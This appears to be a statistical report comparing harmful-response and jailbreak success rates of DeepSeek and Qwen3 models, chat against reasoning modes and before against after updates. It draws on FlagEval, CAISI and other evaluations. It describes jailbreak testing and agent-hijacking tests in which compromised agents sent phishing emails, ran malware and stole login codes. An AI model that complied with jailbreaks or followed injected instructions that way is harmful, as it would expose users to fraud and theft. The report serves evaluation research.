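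| Qwen3-32B | 7.6%, 23.1% (+15.5) | 4.5%, 30.2% (+25.7) | 13.5%, 28.9% (+15.4) |

All 12 gaps are positive, which is much more consistent than the results for DeepSeek, but some are small in absolute terms. The 3.8-point gaps on AgentHarm come from two more harmful answers out of 52 (own arithmetic), and the 4.5-point gap for the 8B model on HarmBench comes from nine more out of 200.

Qwen3-32B had an unusually large gap on HarmBench. It was the safest of the four models with reasoning off and the least safe with reasoning on. Size alone doesn't explain this well, because the gap is larger at 4B than at 8B. Alibaba put the 32B model through all four stages of post-training, whereas the other three learned mainly by imitating larger Qwen3 models. The 32B model's gap may therefore reflect its training as well as its reasoning.

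The 32B result is also the least useful for judging the 2507 update, because Alibaba didn't release a 2507 version of that model. The two smaller models it did update, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had original gaps of between 3.8 and 9.1 points. Yan and colleagues didn't test the 235-billion-parameter model.

Yan and colleagues also looked for the source of the gap inside Qwen3-4B. The network's internal activity clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones in both modes. But it clearly separated refusals from harmful answers only with reasoning off, especially around the empty reasoning block that precedes a direct reply. With reasoning on, the two overlapped. This suggests that the model's refusals depended partly on the format of a direct reply, and that the same weights can be safer in one mode without recognising harm any better.

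*SafeRBench* found that Qwen3's safety gap is positive at some model sizes and negative at others. The positive gaps that Yan and colleagues found at four sizes may therefore not hold on other tests.

### The range of gaps

All rates in the next table are harmful-response or attack success rates, so a positive gap means the reasoning model was less safe. The gaps, the CNSafe averages and the rates converted from safety scores were calculated for this report.

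| Study and test | Chat | Reasoning | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1, plain prompts** | | | |
| Ying and colleagues, CNSafe in English | 12.9% | 62.2% | +49.3 |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench, reasoning included | 33.0% | 65.0% | +32.0 |
| Ying and colleagues, CNSafe in Chinese | 9.3% | 22.5% | +13.2 |
| Marjanović and colleagues, HarmBench | 18.0% | 30.0% | +12.0 |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench, reasoning hidden | 33.0% | 42.0% | +9.0 |
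| DeepSeek, own questions | 17.6% | 25.2% | +7.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CHiSafetyBench | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 |
| *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, AIR-Bench | 61.2% | 48.4% | −12.8 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1, jailbreak prompts** | | | |
| DeepSeek, own questions | 36.4% | 85.9% | +49.5 |
| Marjanović and colleagues, HarmBench | 66.0% | 72.5% | +6.5 |
| *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, WildGuard | 84.6% | 73.9% | −10.6 |
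| Ying and colleagues, CNSafe | Often 95–100% | Typically 80–95% | Negative |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1, security tests** | | | |
| *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, code interpreter | 17.8% | 50.4% | +32.6 |
| *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, cyberattacks | 85.4% | 92.6% | +7.2 |
| *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, prompt injection | 34.3% | 40.2% | +6.0 |
| **Qwen3, reasoning off and on** | | | |
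| Yan and colleagues, 32B, three tests | 4.5–13.5% | 23.1–30.2% | +15.4 to +25.7 |
| Yan and colleagues, three other models, three tests | 7.4–25.0% | 14.1–30.8% | +3.8 to +9.1 |

The measured gap between V3 and R1 ranges from −12.8 to +49.5 points, too wide a range for a single figure to summarize. Four of the eight results on plain prompts lie between 7.6 and 13.2 points, so about 10 points is a reasonable starting figure for that kind of test. There is no such figure for jailbreak prompts, because the studies disagree even on whether the gap is positive or negative.

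Whether an update looks important can therefore depend on the test. A 10-point shift would be larger than the gap between reasoning and chat models on DeepSeek's own questions, but only a fifth of the gap on CNSafe in English.

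## How large was the Qwen3 update's effect beside its reasoning gap?

On jailbreak prompts, the July 2025 update lowered the harmful-response rate of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model by about 44 percentage points without reasoning and 46 points with it. The gap between the reasoning and chat models was only 7 points before the update and 5 after. On plain prompts, the chat model's rate barely changed, but the reasoning model's rate fell by 21 points and the 17.5-point gap between them disappeared.

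These results come from *FlagEval Findings Report*, which ran the same test on both modes of the April model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and on the two July models that replaced it. The reasoning gaps and the update shifts are therefore directly comparable.

### FlagEval's safety test

The FlagEval team wrote new prompts because developers may have trained their models on public benchmarks. For the plain prompts, the team gave language models examples from HarmBench and had them write similar requests, then checked, edited and filtered the results by hand. It kept 20 prompts in each of six categories: chemical and biological weapons and drugs, cybercrime, misinformation, harassment, illegal activity, and general harm.

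For the jailbreak prompts, the team had open-source models generate candidates from tactics in WildTeaming, a 2024 research project. A classifier removed off-topic candidates and a judge model removed those with little potential for harm, leaving 96 prompts. The wording was new, but the tactics had been public for about a year, so Alibaba could have trained the July models to resist them. If it did, the July scores may overstate how well the models resist unfamiliar tactics.

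The grading follows a published rubric called StrongREJECT:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal ("refused" = 1) always scores zero. Any other answer ("refused" = 0) scores the average of its marks for being specific and convincing, each from 0 to 1, so a vague or useless answer scores low even if the model was willing to help. The published Qwen3 rates all correspond to whole numbers of prompts, such as 15 out of 120 for 12.5% (own arithmetic), so the team probably converted each score to a success or a failure.

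A drop in capability doesn't explain the July results, though it could make a model look safer under this rubric. On FlagEval's code-breaking puzzles, the chat model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 60.5% and the reasoning model's from 34.2% to 67.1%.

The team ran most models through their developers' own services and named DeepSeek's models as the exception. If Alibaba's service filtered requests or answers, the Qwen3 rates reflect that filtering as well as the models' behaviour.

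### From four rates to two gaps and two shifts

The table gives the harmful-response rates that the FlagEval team published. The differences are in percentage points (own arithmetic).

| | April 2025 | July 2025 | Update shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompts** | | | |
| Chat | 12.5% | 10.0% | −2.5 |
| Reasoning | 30.0% | 9.2% | −20.8 |
| Reasoning gap | +17.5 | −0.8 | −18.3 (change in the gap) |
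| **Jailbreak prompts** | | | |
| Chat | 56.2% | 12.5% | −43.7 |
| Reasoning | 63.5% | 17.7% | −45.8 |
| Reasoning gap | +7.3 | +5.2 | −2.1 (change in the gap) |

On jailbreak prompts, the reasoning model scored 7.3 points higher than the chat model in April (63.5 against 56.2) and 5.2 points higher in July (17.7 against 12.5). With the update, the chat model's score fell by 43.7 points and the reasoning model's by 45.8. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points because the reasoning model's score fell by that much more.

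On plain prompts, the gap between the reasoning and chat models was 30.0 − 12.5 = +17.5 points in April and 9.2 − 10.0 = −0.8 points in July. Between those months, the chat model shifted by 10.0 − 12.5 = −2.5 points and the reasoning model by 9.2 − 30.0 = −20.8 points. The gap therefore changed by −0.8 − 17.5 = −18.3 points, which again equals the difference between the two shifts, −20.8 − (−2.5).

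### On jailbreak prompts, both models improved together

In both modes, the drop in harmful answers to jailbreak prompts after the update was at least six times the April reasoning gap and more than eight times the July gap (own arithmetic). In April, the chat mode gave harmful answers to 54 of the 96 prompts and the reasoning mode to 61. In July, the numbers were 12 and 17.

The release date therefore affected safety far more than whether the model reasoned. The July reasoning model was much safer than the April chat mode, so someone choosing among the four options would have done better to insist on a July model than on a chat model.

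A test of Qwen3-235B with and without reasoning would be badly misleading if it compared versions from different dates. Comparing the April reasoning mode with the July chat model gives a gap of +51.0 points, which might suggest that reasoning makes jailbreaks far more effective. Comparing the July reasoning model with the April chat mode gives a gap of −38.5 points, which might suggest the opposite (own arithmetic).

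An improvement shared by both models leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the large shifts do not show that the reasoning gap was a fluke. The jailbreak gap was fairly stable, at 7.3 points in April and 5.2 in July. We would expect this if reasoning consistently made the models slightly less safe, but the gaps amount to only seven and five prompts, so they could be due to chance.

The absolute gap shrank between April and July, but the relative gap grew. The reasoning mode gave 13% more harmful answers than the chat mode in April, and the July reasoning model gave 42% more than the July chat model (own arithmetic). The July models gave so few harmful answers that neither trend deserves much weight.

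### On plain prompts, the reasoning gap disappeared

On plain prompts, the reasoning model shifted by −20.8 points, slightly more than the April gap of 17.5 points. The chat model shifted by −2.5 points, about a seventh of that gap (own arithmetic). A developer who looked only at the chat model would have concluded that the update barely affected safety on direct requests.

The next table shows how many of the 20 prompts in each category got a harmful answer, calculated from FlagEval's percentages (own arithmetic).

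| Category | April chat | April reasoning | July chat | July reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons and drugs | 5 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Cybercrime | 3 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| General harm | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Illegal activity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harassment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 120 | 15 | 36 | 12 | 11 |

In April, the reasoning mode gave 21 more harmful answers than the chat mode, and 17 of those were on weapons and drugs, misinformation, and cybercrime. The reasoning mode gave harmful answers to half of the prompts in each of these categories. By July, the reasoning model was slightly safer than the chat model on weapons and drugs and on misinformation, and slightly less safe on cybercrime. The gap therefore closed across several topics, not just in one unusual category.

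The models refused nearly all the harassment and illegal activity prompts in both April and July, so those prompts reveal very little. Leaving them out raises the April gap from 17.5 to 25 points, while the July gap is −1.3 points (own arithmetic). The gap is gone by July with or without them.

The chat model had less room to improve than the reasoning model because its rate started at only 12.5%, but that explains only part of the difference. The chat model's rate fell by a fifth of its starting value, while the reasoning model's fell by more than two thirds (own arithmetic).

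The July reasoning model still writes out its reasoning, so reasoning before answering did not make the April gap on plain prompts unavoidable. But this conclusion depends on the team's main grading, and a second grading in the same report suggests the opposite.

### Why an average would hide both results

In a two-factor experiment, a factor's main effect is its average effect, and the factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here the factors are the update and reasoning, and the change in the gap measures their interaction.

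On jailbreak prompts, the average update shift is −44.8 points, the average reasoning gap is +6.3 points and the interaction is −2.1 points (own arithmetic). These averages summarize the results well because the update had about the same effect with and without reasoning. On plain prompts, the average update shift is −11.7 points and the average reasoning gap is +8.4 points, but the interaction is −18.3 points, so the averages don't describe either model or either date well. The chat model improved by far less than 11.7 points and the reasoning model by far more, while the reasoning gap fell from 17.5 points in April to close to zero in July.

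The update removed the reasoning gap on one kind of prompt and left most of a smaller gap on the other. Combining all 216 prompts would hide this difference. The combined gap falls from 13.0 points in April to 1.9 points in July (own arithmetic), which wrongly suggests that reasoning reduced safety in a single, general way and that the update nearly removed that effect.

The FlagEval team concludes more loosely, from all the models it tested, that reasoning has a "mixed effect" on safety. The Qwen3 results fit that description and also show that the effect can change within one model line in three months.

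### From two modes of one model to two models

The April gap is between two modes of one checkpoint, while the July gap is between two checkpoints that Alibaba trained separately. The FlagEval team calls the chat version the "non-thinking counterpart" in both cases.

The plain-prompt gap could therefore have disappeared because of better safety training, the split into two models, or both. The split might have helped because each model then had to learn to refuse in only one format. Yan and colleagues found that the April Qwen3-4B's refusals depended partly on the format of a direct reply. If the same was true of the 235B model, its April safety training may have worked better in chat mode than in reasoning mode. This explanation fits the results, but FlagEval's test cannot confirm it because Alibaba did not release an updated hybrid in July for comparison.

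As with the separately trained Olmo 3 models, the July gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning may have made the model less safe, and Alibaba may have offset that with extra safety training, so a gap of −0.8 points does not show that reasoning has no effect on safety.

The April comparison is better controlled but still imperfect, because the training examples may have taught the model more about refusing in one mode than in the other.

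When Alibaba trains chat and reasoning models separately, the gap between them can vary a lot from one pair to another. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B also comes as a chat model and a reasoning model. In FlagEval's test, the chat model gave harmful answers to 10.0% of plain prompts and 28.1% of jailbreak prompts, while the reasoning model's rates were 5.8% and 4.2%. The reasoning gap was therefore −4.2 points on plain prompts and −23.9 points on jailbreak prompts (own arithmetic). The 235B pair, also made by Alibaba and given the same test, had a small positive gap on jailbreak prompts. The 80B and 235B models differ in size and design, so the difference between them is not an update shift.

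### Could post-training alone have caused the change?

Alibaba has not said whether the July models share the April model's base, so the shifts after the update may partly reflect more pre-training. Post-training can, however, produce changes of this size. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba later trained the April version of Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. The model's safety score rose from about 60 to over 97 in both modes, an increase of roughly 37 points (own arithmetic).

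This resembles the jailbreak result, where both models improved by similar amounts, but this experiment used a much smaller model and a different judge, and its training was aimed at safety. Alibaba has not said whether it used a similar reward for the July models. Replicate's *qwen3 235b a22b instruct 2507*, a copy of the chat model's card, highlights better general abilities, broader knowledge, closer alignment with user preferences and better handling of long texts. None of these suggests a 44-point fall in jailbreak success.

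When Alibaba rewarded the model in the 4B experiment only for safety, it became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. Its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests barely changed, so those tests did not reveal the excessive refusals. Alibaba then added a penalty for such refusals, and the rise in the safety score to over 97 comes from that version.

The July models might likewise have become safer partly by refusing more harmless requests, and their better puzzle scores do not rule this out. FlagEval's safety prompts are all harmful, so they cannot test this. The chat model's results are slight evidence against a broad rise in refusals. If it had started refusing everything that looked risky, its rate on plain prompts should have fallen sharply too, but it fell by only three prompts out of 120. The model could still have started refusing requests with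 the unusual wording common in jailbreak prompts, including harmless ones.

### Do other tests agree?

Several other studies tested some of these models, but they cover only part of the comparison. They agree most on the reasoning gap in the April models. Latif and colleagues tested four small April models with reasoning off and on, and the rate of harmful responses was higher with reasoning on at every size.

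| April model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gap (points, own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 |

The gap for the 8B model was too small to be statistically significant. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap for that model on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests without reasoning and 2.7% with it, a gap of 1.7 points (own arithmetic).

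These gaps are much smaller than the 17.5 points for the 235B model on FlagEval's plain prompts. The closest match is Qwen3-32B, for which Yan and colleagues found gaps of 15.4 to 25.7 points. Alibaba gave both models the full post-training that the smaller ones skipped, so the larger April gaps may have come from that process. If they did, a new round of post-training could plausibly remove them. Size may also contribute, since the two models with large gaps are the two largest.

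Latif and colleagues also reworded harmful requests in 20 styles. With the most effective style, the April models complied with 97.9% to 99.1% of requests when reasoning and 92.6% to 95.3% when not. This is consistent with FlagEval's April jailbreak results, in which both modes did badly and the reasoning mode slightly worse. But rates this close to 100% left little room for a larger gap.

There is much less evidence about the update itself. Testing the July versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B would be a useful check on FlagEval's result. Yan and colleagues measured April gaps of only 3.8 to 9.1 points for these two sizes. If the July versions closed gaps of that size, the change would be much smaller than the 18.3-point change FlagEval found on plain prompts for the largest model. The shared improvement on jailbreak prompts could still be just as large.

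Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives the July chat model an average safety score of 0.79 out of 1. The model scored highest on legal and rights-related risks (0.88) and lowest on system and operational risks (0.61). The table has no scores for the April model or the July reasoning model, so it can't be used to measure the update's effect or the reasoning gap. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.48, but the difference of 0.31 (own arithmetic) could reflect differences between the two developers as well as between chat and reasoning models.

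*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) compared the April and July models as agents, but it measured ability, not safety. The July chat model had the best overall score on its set of business tasks. The April model without reasoning barely beat Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model from the previous generation, and clearly lost to Qwen2.5-72B. Even with reasoning on, none of the April models from 4B to 32B scored above Qwen2.5-72B.

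The update therefore greatly improved the chat model's performance as an agent, much as it improved its resistance to jailbreaks in conversation. But neither the business tasks nor FlagEval's prompts can replace a test of prompt injection, because a more capable agent could also carry out malicious instructions more successfully.

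## How large were the effects of the DeepSeek updates?

After the May 2025 update, R1 still answered 94% of malicious requests in a US government test that used a common jailbreak, so the update can't have lowered that rate by more than 6 percentage points. On FlagEval's jailbreak prompts, V3.1's harmful-response rate was 32 points lower without reasoning and 15 points lower with it than the rates of the models it replaced in August. V3.1's extra pre-training may account for some of that drop. Neither evaluation included the original V3, so neither shows how the March update changed the chat model.

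### CAISI's tests of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models for the US government. In September 2025, it published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the main results. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights and not through DeepSeek's service, so the company's filters could not have affected the scores.

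The evaluation had a political purpose. It responded to a White House plan that calls for tests of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to be cautious about its comparisons between American and Chinese models, but it matters less for a comparison between two versions of R1.

With the jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model. If that ranking holds for this test, the original R1 responded to at least 94% of the requests, and the update lowered the rate by at most 6 points (own arithmetic). Ticong's range for DeepSeek's models, 95% to 100%, doesn't quite match NIST's 94% but also allows a shift of only a few points.

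CAISI also tested agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST reports that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. This ratio doesn't give the actual rate, which would be 12% if the American average were 1% and 60% if it were 5% (own arithmetic, reading the ratio as a multiple of 12).

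Press coverage gives rates for single tasks. Ticong reports that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none. The 11-point difference between R1 and V3.1 doesn't measure the effect of an update, because the two figures come from different tasks. Ticong doesn't say whether "R1" is the January or the May version.

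NIST's ranking shows the direction of the changes. R1-0528 was harder to hijack than R1, but V3.1 was easier to hijack than R1-0528, even though it performed best of the three on CAISI's capability tests. This is possible because a more capable agent may also be better at completing an attacker's task. NIST doesn't specify whether V3.1 ran with reasoning on, so its worse security could come from its mode as well as from the new release.

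### Why a test near 100% hides an update's effect

When a model answers nearly every request, even a large relative change in refusals produces only a small shift in percentage points. Suppose R1 answered 98% of CAISI's jailbreak requests. R1-0528, which answered 94%, would then have refused three times as many requests as R1 (6% instead of 2%), but the update shift would be only −4 points.

Shifts from different starting points are easier to compare using odds, the number of requests answered for each one refused. In the example, the drop from 98% to 94% answered lowers the odds from 49 to about 15.7, or by roughly two thirds. If the odds fell by the same proportion for a model that answered half of all requests, its rate would drop to 24%, a shift of −26 points instead of −4 (own arithmetic). Safety training needn't change the odds by the same proportion at every starting rate, but a small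 shift near 100% could still reflect a substantial change in the model.

In a more recent study of another Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail each response contained. With this second measure, two models that comply equally often can still get different scores. On malicious requests about cyberattacks, the most effective jailbreak tended to reduce the level of detail in GLM-5.2's responses.

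A test can also miss changes when the rate is close to zero. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so CAISI also used an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than other models with public weights, but fewer than the closed American models.

Testing with old attacks can also make an update look better than it is. CAISI reports that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose dramatically when CAISI developed new attacks for the upgraded model. A change after an update, if measured with a fixed set of attacks, therefore describes resistance to those attacks and may not hold when attackers use new ones.

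### FlagEval's results for V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1

*FlagEval Findings Report* has results for an older pair of DeepSeek chat and reasoning models, V3-0324 and R1-0528, and for the two modes of the newer V3.1. The rates in the table are FlagEval's, and the differences are in percentage points (own arithmetic).

| | V3-0324 and R1-0528 | V3.1 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompts** | | | |
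| Chat | 30.8% | 28.3% | −2.5 |
| Reasoning | 30.0% | 26.7% | −3.3 |
| Reasoning gap | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 (change in the gap) |
| **Jailbreak prompts** | | | |
| Chat | 66.7% | 34.4% | −32.3 |
| Reasoning | 39.6% | 25.0% | −14.6 |
| Reasoning gap | −27.1 | −9.4 | +17.7 (change in the gap) |

On jailbreak prompts, the reasoning model was safer than the chat model at both dates. DeepSeek found the opposite for the original V3 and R1, as did Marjanović and colleagues, but two other early studies found R1 safer.

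The chat model's rate fell by 32.3 points, more than the gap between the reasoning and chat models at either date. The reasoning model's rate fell by 14.6 points, about half the older gap and one and a half times the newer one (own arithmetic). The gap shrank because the chat model improved more. As with the Qwen3 models, comparing models from different release dates can reverse the result. R1-0528's rate was 5.2 points higher than that of V3.1 without reasoning (own arithmetic), so comparing only those two would suggest that reasoning made DeepSeek's models less safe.

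V3.1 and the April version of Qwen3-235B-A22B are both hybrid models, but turning on reasoning lowered V3.1's rates on both kinds of prompt and raised Qwen3's. This is hard to explain if reasoning has one fixed effect on safety.

V3.1's chat mode may also have done some reasoning. The FlagEval team noticed that hybrid models with reasoning switched off often worked through word puzzles at great length in their answers. On one set of these puzzles, accuracy was 5.6% for V3-0324, 45.2% for V3.1's chat mode and 50.0% for R1-0528. If V3.1's chat mode also worked through jailbreak prompts this way, which can't be determined from the safety scores alone, some of its 32-point improvement could have come from reasoning.

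### On plain prompts, both DeepSeek models were equally unsafe

V3-0324 and R1-0528 gave harmful answers to plain prompts at almost the same rate overall, and at similar rates in the individual categories. The next table shows how many of the 20 prompts in each category got a harmful answer, calculated here from FlagEval's percentages.

| Category | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1 chat | V3.1 reasoning |
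|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 15 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Chemical and biological weapons and drugs | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| General harm | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Harassment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Illegal activity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 120 | 37 | 36 | 34 | 32 |

The two older models never differ by more than one prompt in a category. A shared base and similar safety training could explain this, as could the reinforcement learning techniques from R1 that were also used to train V3-0324.

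The July Qwen3 models had the same reasoning gap of −0.8 points, but their harmful-response rates were about 10%, while DeepSeek's were about 30%. V3-0324, a chat model, gave harmful responses slightly more often than the April Qwen3 did with reasoning on. A gap near zero can therefore occur whether the reasoning and chat models both have low harmful-response rates or both have high ones.

V3.1's overall shifts were small, but the changes within some categories were larger. Its chat mode gave six fewer harmful answers on cybercrime than V3-0324 but four more on misinformation. Its reasoning mode gave four fewer on cybercrime than R1-0528 and two more on misinformation. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether V3.1 was safer, depending on whether they built a security tool or ran a news site.

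The reasoning model improved more under FlagEval's second grading. A judge model rated 31.9% of R1-0528's responses and 19.2% of V3.1's as detailed enough to help with a harmful activity, a fall of 12.7 points (own arithmetic), compared with 3.3 in the main grading. The written reasoning contained risky material in 6.7% of R1-0528's responses and none of V3.1's. Both models' reasoning recognized that a request might be controversial at least 99% of the time, so their harmful answers rarely came from failing to notice the problem.

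### Where the models ran

One weakness of these comparisons is that the models may not all have run on the same service. DeepSeek had reassigned V3's and R1's names on its service to V3.1, so the FlagEval team used both that service and outside providers. If V3.1 ran on DeepSeek's service and the older models ran elsewhere, a filter on that service could account for part of V3.1's improvement.

A filter probably doesn't explain the whole effect. DeepSeek's risk control system had cut V3's and R1's rates of unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts to below 5%. V3.1's rates on FlagEval's prompts are far higher, which suggests that no equally strict filter was active.

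Hosting may also help explain why FlagEval and CAISI got different results for R1-0528. The same checkpoint's rate was 39.6% on FlagEval's jailbreak prompts and 94% on CAISI's, a difference of 54.4 points (own arithmetic). In its 2026 assessment, CAISI warns that tests run through a developer's or outside provider's service may give different results from tests on CAISI's own servers, especially for security and safeguards.

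The tests also differ in their prompts and grading. CAISI used one common jailbreak, while FlagEval used many tactics and marked down vague answers. Whatever the cause, R1-0528's rate differed more between the two tests than either mode's FlagEval score changed with V3.1's release.

### The four original checkpoints on one test

Fully comparing the updates that kept DeepSeek's base model requires testing V3, R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528 on the same test. Each evaluation discussed so far covers a different part of this comparison.

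| Evaluation | V3 | R1 | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 studies | Yes | Yes | No | No | Old reasoning gap |
| CAISI | No | Yes | No | Yes | Reasoning model's update shift |
| FlagEval | No | No | Yes | Yes | New reasoning gap |

If all three measurements came from one test, they would be enough to calculate the missing one:

chat model's update shift = reasoning model's update shift − new gap + old gap

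The formula can give impossible results when its inputs come from different tests. For jailbreak prompts, the reasoning model's shift is between −6 and 0 points in CAISI's results, the new gap is −27.1 points in FlagEval's, and the old gap is +49.5 points in DeepSeek's own test. These figures imply that the chat model's rate rose by 70.6 to 76.6 points (own arithmetic). V3 started at 36.4% on DeepSeek's test, so V3-0324 would have had to give harmful answers to at least 107% of the prompts.

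The old gap of −10.6 points from *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* instead gives a rise of 10.5 to 16.5 points (own arithmetic). This range is more plausible but no better supported, because it also combines three sets of prompts and three grading methods.

The same problem affects the plain prompts. Several early studies found R1 about 10 points less safe than V3, but FlagEval found almost no gap between their successors. The updates may have made R1 safer or V3 less safe, or FlagEval's prompts might not have shown a gap between the original models either. Testing the original V3 and R1 on FlagEval's 216 prompts would distinguish these possibilities.

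### R1-0528 became more restrictive about Chinese politics

The clearest before-and-after change in the R1 line is in political censorship. *DeepSeek’s updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* reports findings from the pseudonymous developer of SpeechMap, a website that compares how models handle controversial subjects. The developer found R1-0528 "substantially" less permissive than earlier DeepSeek releases and called it the most censored so far on criticism of the Chinese government.

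China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes the same SpeechMap data and adds that R1-0528 consistently answered sensitive questions about China with standard government phrases. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites an example from China Media Project researcher Alex Colville. When asked to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, the January version of R1 answered in detail, though with a slant towards the official view. R1-0528 gave less information and defended China's position more emphatically.

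These accounts overlap, so they count as one set of tests and one example rather than three independent findings. They are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

CAISI measured censorship as the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers supported. In the September 2025 evaluation, which used 190 questions according to Daily Security Review, V3.1 echoed misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2% to 3%, according to Ticong. In a later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported a score of about 26% for R1-0528 in Chinese.

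CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then and warns that the scores aren't directly comparable with those from September, so we can't conclude that V3.1 was 14 points less censored than R1-0528.

The May update therefore made R1 more restrictive about politics and, according to CAISI's ranking, somewhat more secure, but R1's result on the jailbreak test improved by at most 6 points. A rise in political refusals is poor evidence of better protection against harm, because a model can refuse more questions about the South China Sea and still answer nearly every malicious request that uses a common jailbreak.

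Political censorship could raise a model's score on some safety tests. If R1-0528 scored higher than R1 on CNSafe or CHiSafetyBench, which follow a Chinese government standard, the gain might partly come from sticking more closely to official positions. HarmBench would be less affected because its requests concern crimes, weapons and similar dangers.

### False answers did not follow the jailbreak results

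DeepSeek claimed that R1-0528 hallucinated less than R1. FlagEval's test of short factual questions didn't include R1, so its results can't be used to check that claim, but they do compare R1-0528 and V3-0324 with V3.1. The team wrote 39 questions about obscure facts, asked each model every question four times, and recorded correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess. The table gives FlagEval's rates of wrong answers and the shifts in percentage points, which were calculated for this report.

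| | V3-0324 and R1-0528 | V3.1 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 22.4% | 32.1% | +9.7 |
| Reasoning | 25.0% | 28.8% | +3.8 |
| Reasoning gap | +2.6 | −3.3 | −5.9 (change in the gap) |

V3.1 gave more wrong answers than the older models in both chat and reasoning modes, but fewer harmful responses to jailbreak prompts. Both changes were largest in the chat model, whose wrong-answer rate rose by 9.7 points and whose harmful-response rate fell by 32.3 points.

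The drop in "I don't know" responses explains only part of the increase. V3-0324 declined to answer 2.6% of the time and R1-0528 1.3%, while V3.1 always answered. The chat model's rate of correct answers also fell from 75.0% to 67.9%, so V3.1 got some questions wrong that V3-0324 usually got right.

The gaps between the reasoning and chat models on this test are small. The FlagEval team says that R1-0528 seemed to hallucinate slightly more than V3-0324, but the 2.6-point difference is only about half the typical variation between repeated runs of either model. The chat model's increase of 9.7 points is nearly twice that variation, so it is more reliable, though it comes from only 39 questions.

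## How much of these differences could be measurement error?

Chance alone could have produced the Qwen3 reasoning gaps of 5 to 7 points on FlagEval's jailbreak prompts, but not the falls of about 45 points after the July update. The results on plain prompts are less certain. FlagEval graded the reasoning models' answers to those prompts twice, and the two gradings lead to different conclusions about whether the update made the model safer.

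### An interval for the difference between two rates

A different set of 96 jailbreak prompts would have given somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off a result could be for that reason. If researchers repeated a test many times with fresh prompts and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ prompts, the interval is approximately

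(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In April, Qwen3's chat mode gave harmful answers to 54 of the 96 jailbreak prompts and its reasoning mode to 61. That is a gap of 7.3 points, and the formula gives a margin of 13.8, so the true gap could be anywhere from −6.5 to +21.1. The chat model's rate fell by 43.7 points after the update, with a margin of 11.9, so even the smallest plausible fall is about 32 points. The table applies the same formula to *FlagEval Findings Report*'s other counts. For the change in the gap, the sum under the square root has four terms, one for each rate.

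| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3, jailbreak prompts** | | |
| April reasoning gap | +7.3 | −6.5 to +21.1 |
| July reasoning gap | +5.2 | −4.9 to +15.3 |
| Chat model's update shift | −43.7 | −55.7 to −31.8 |
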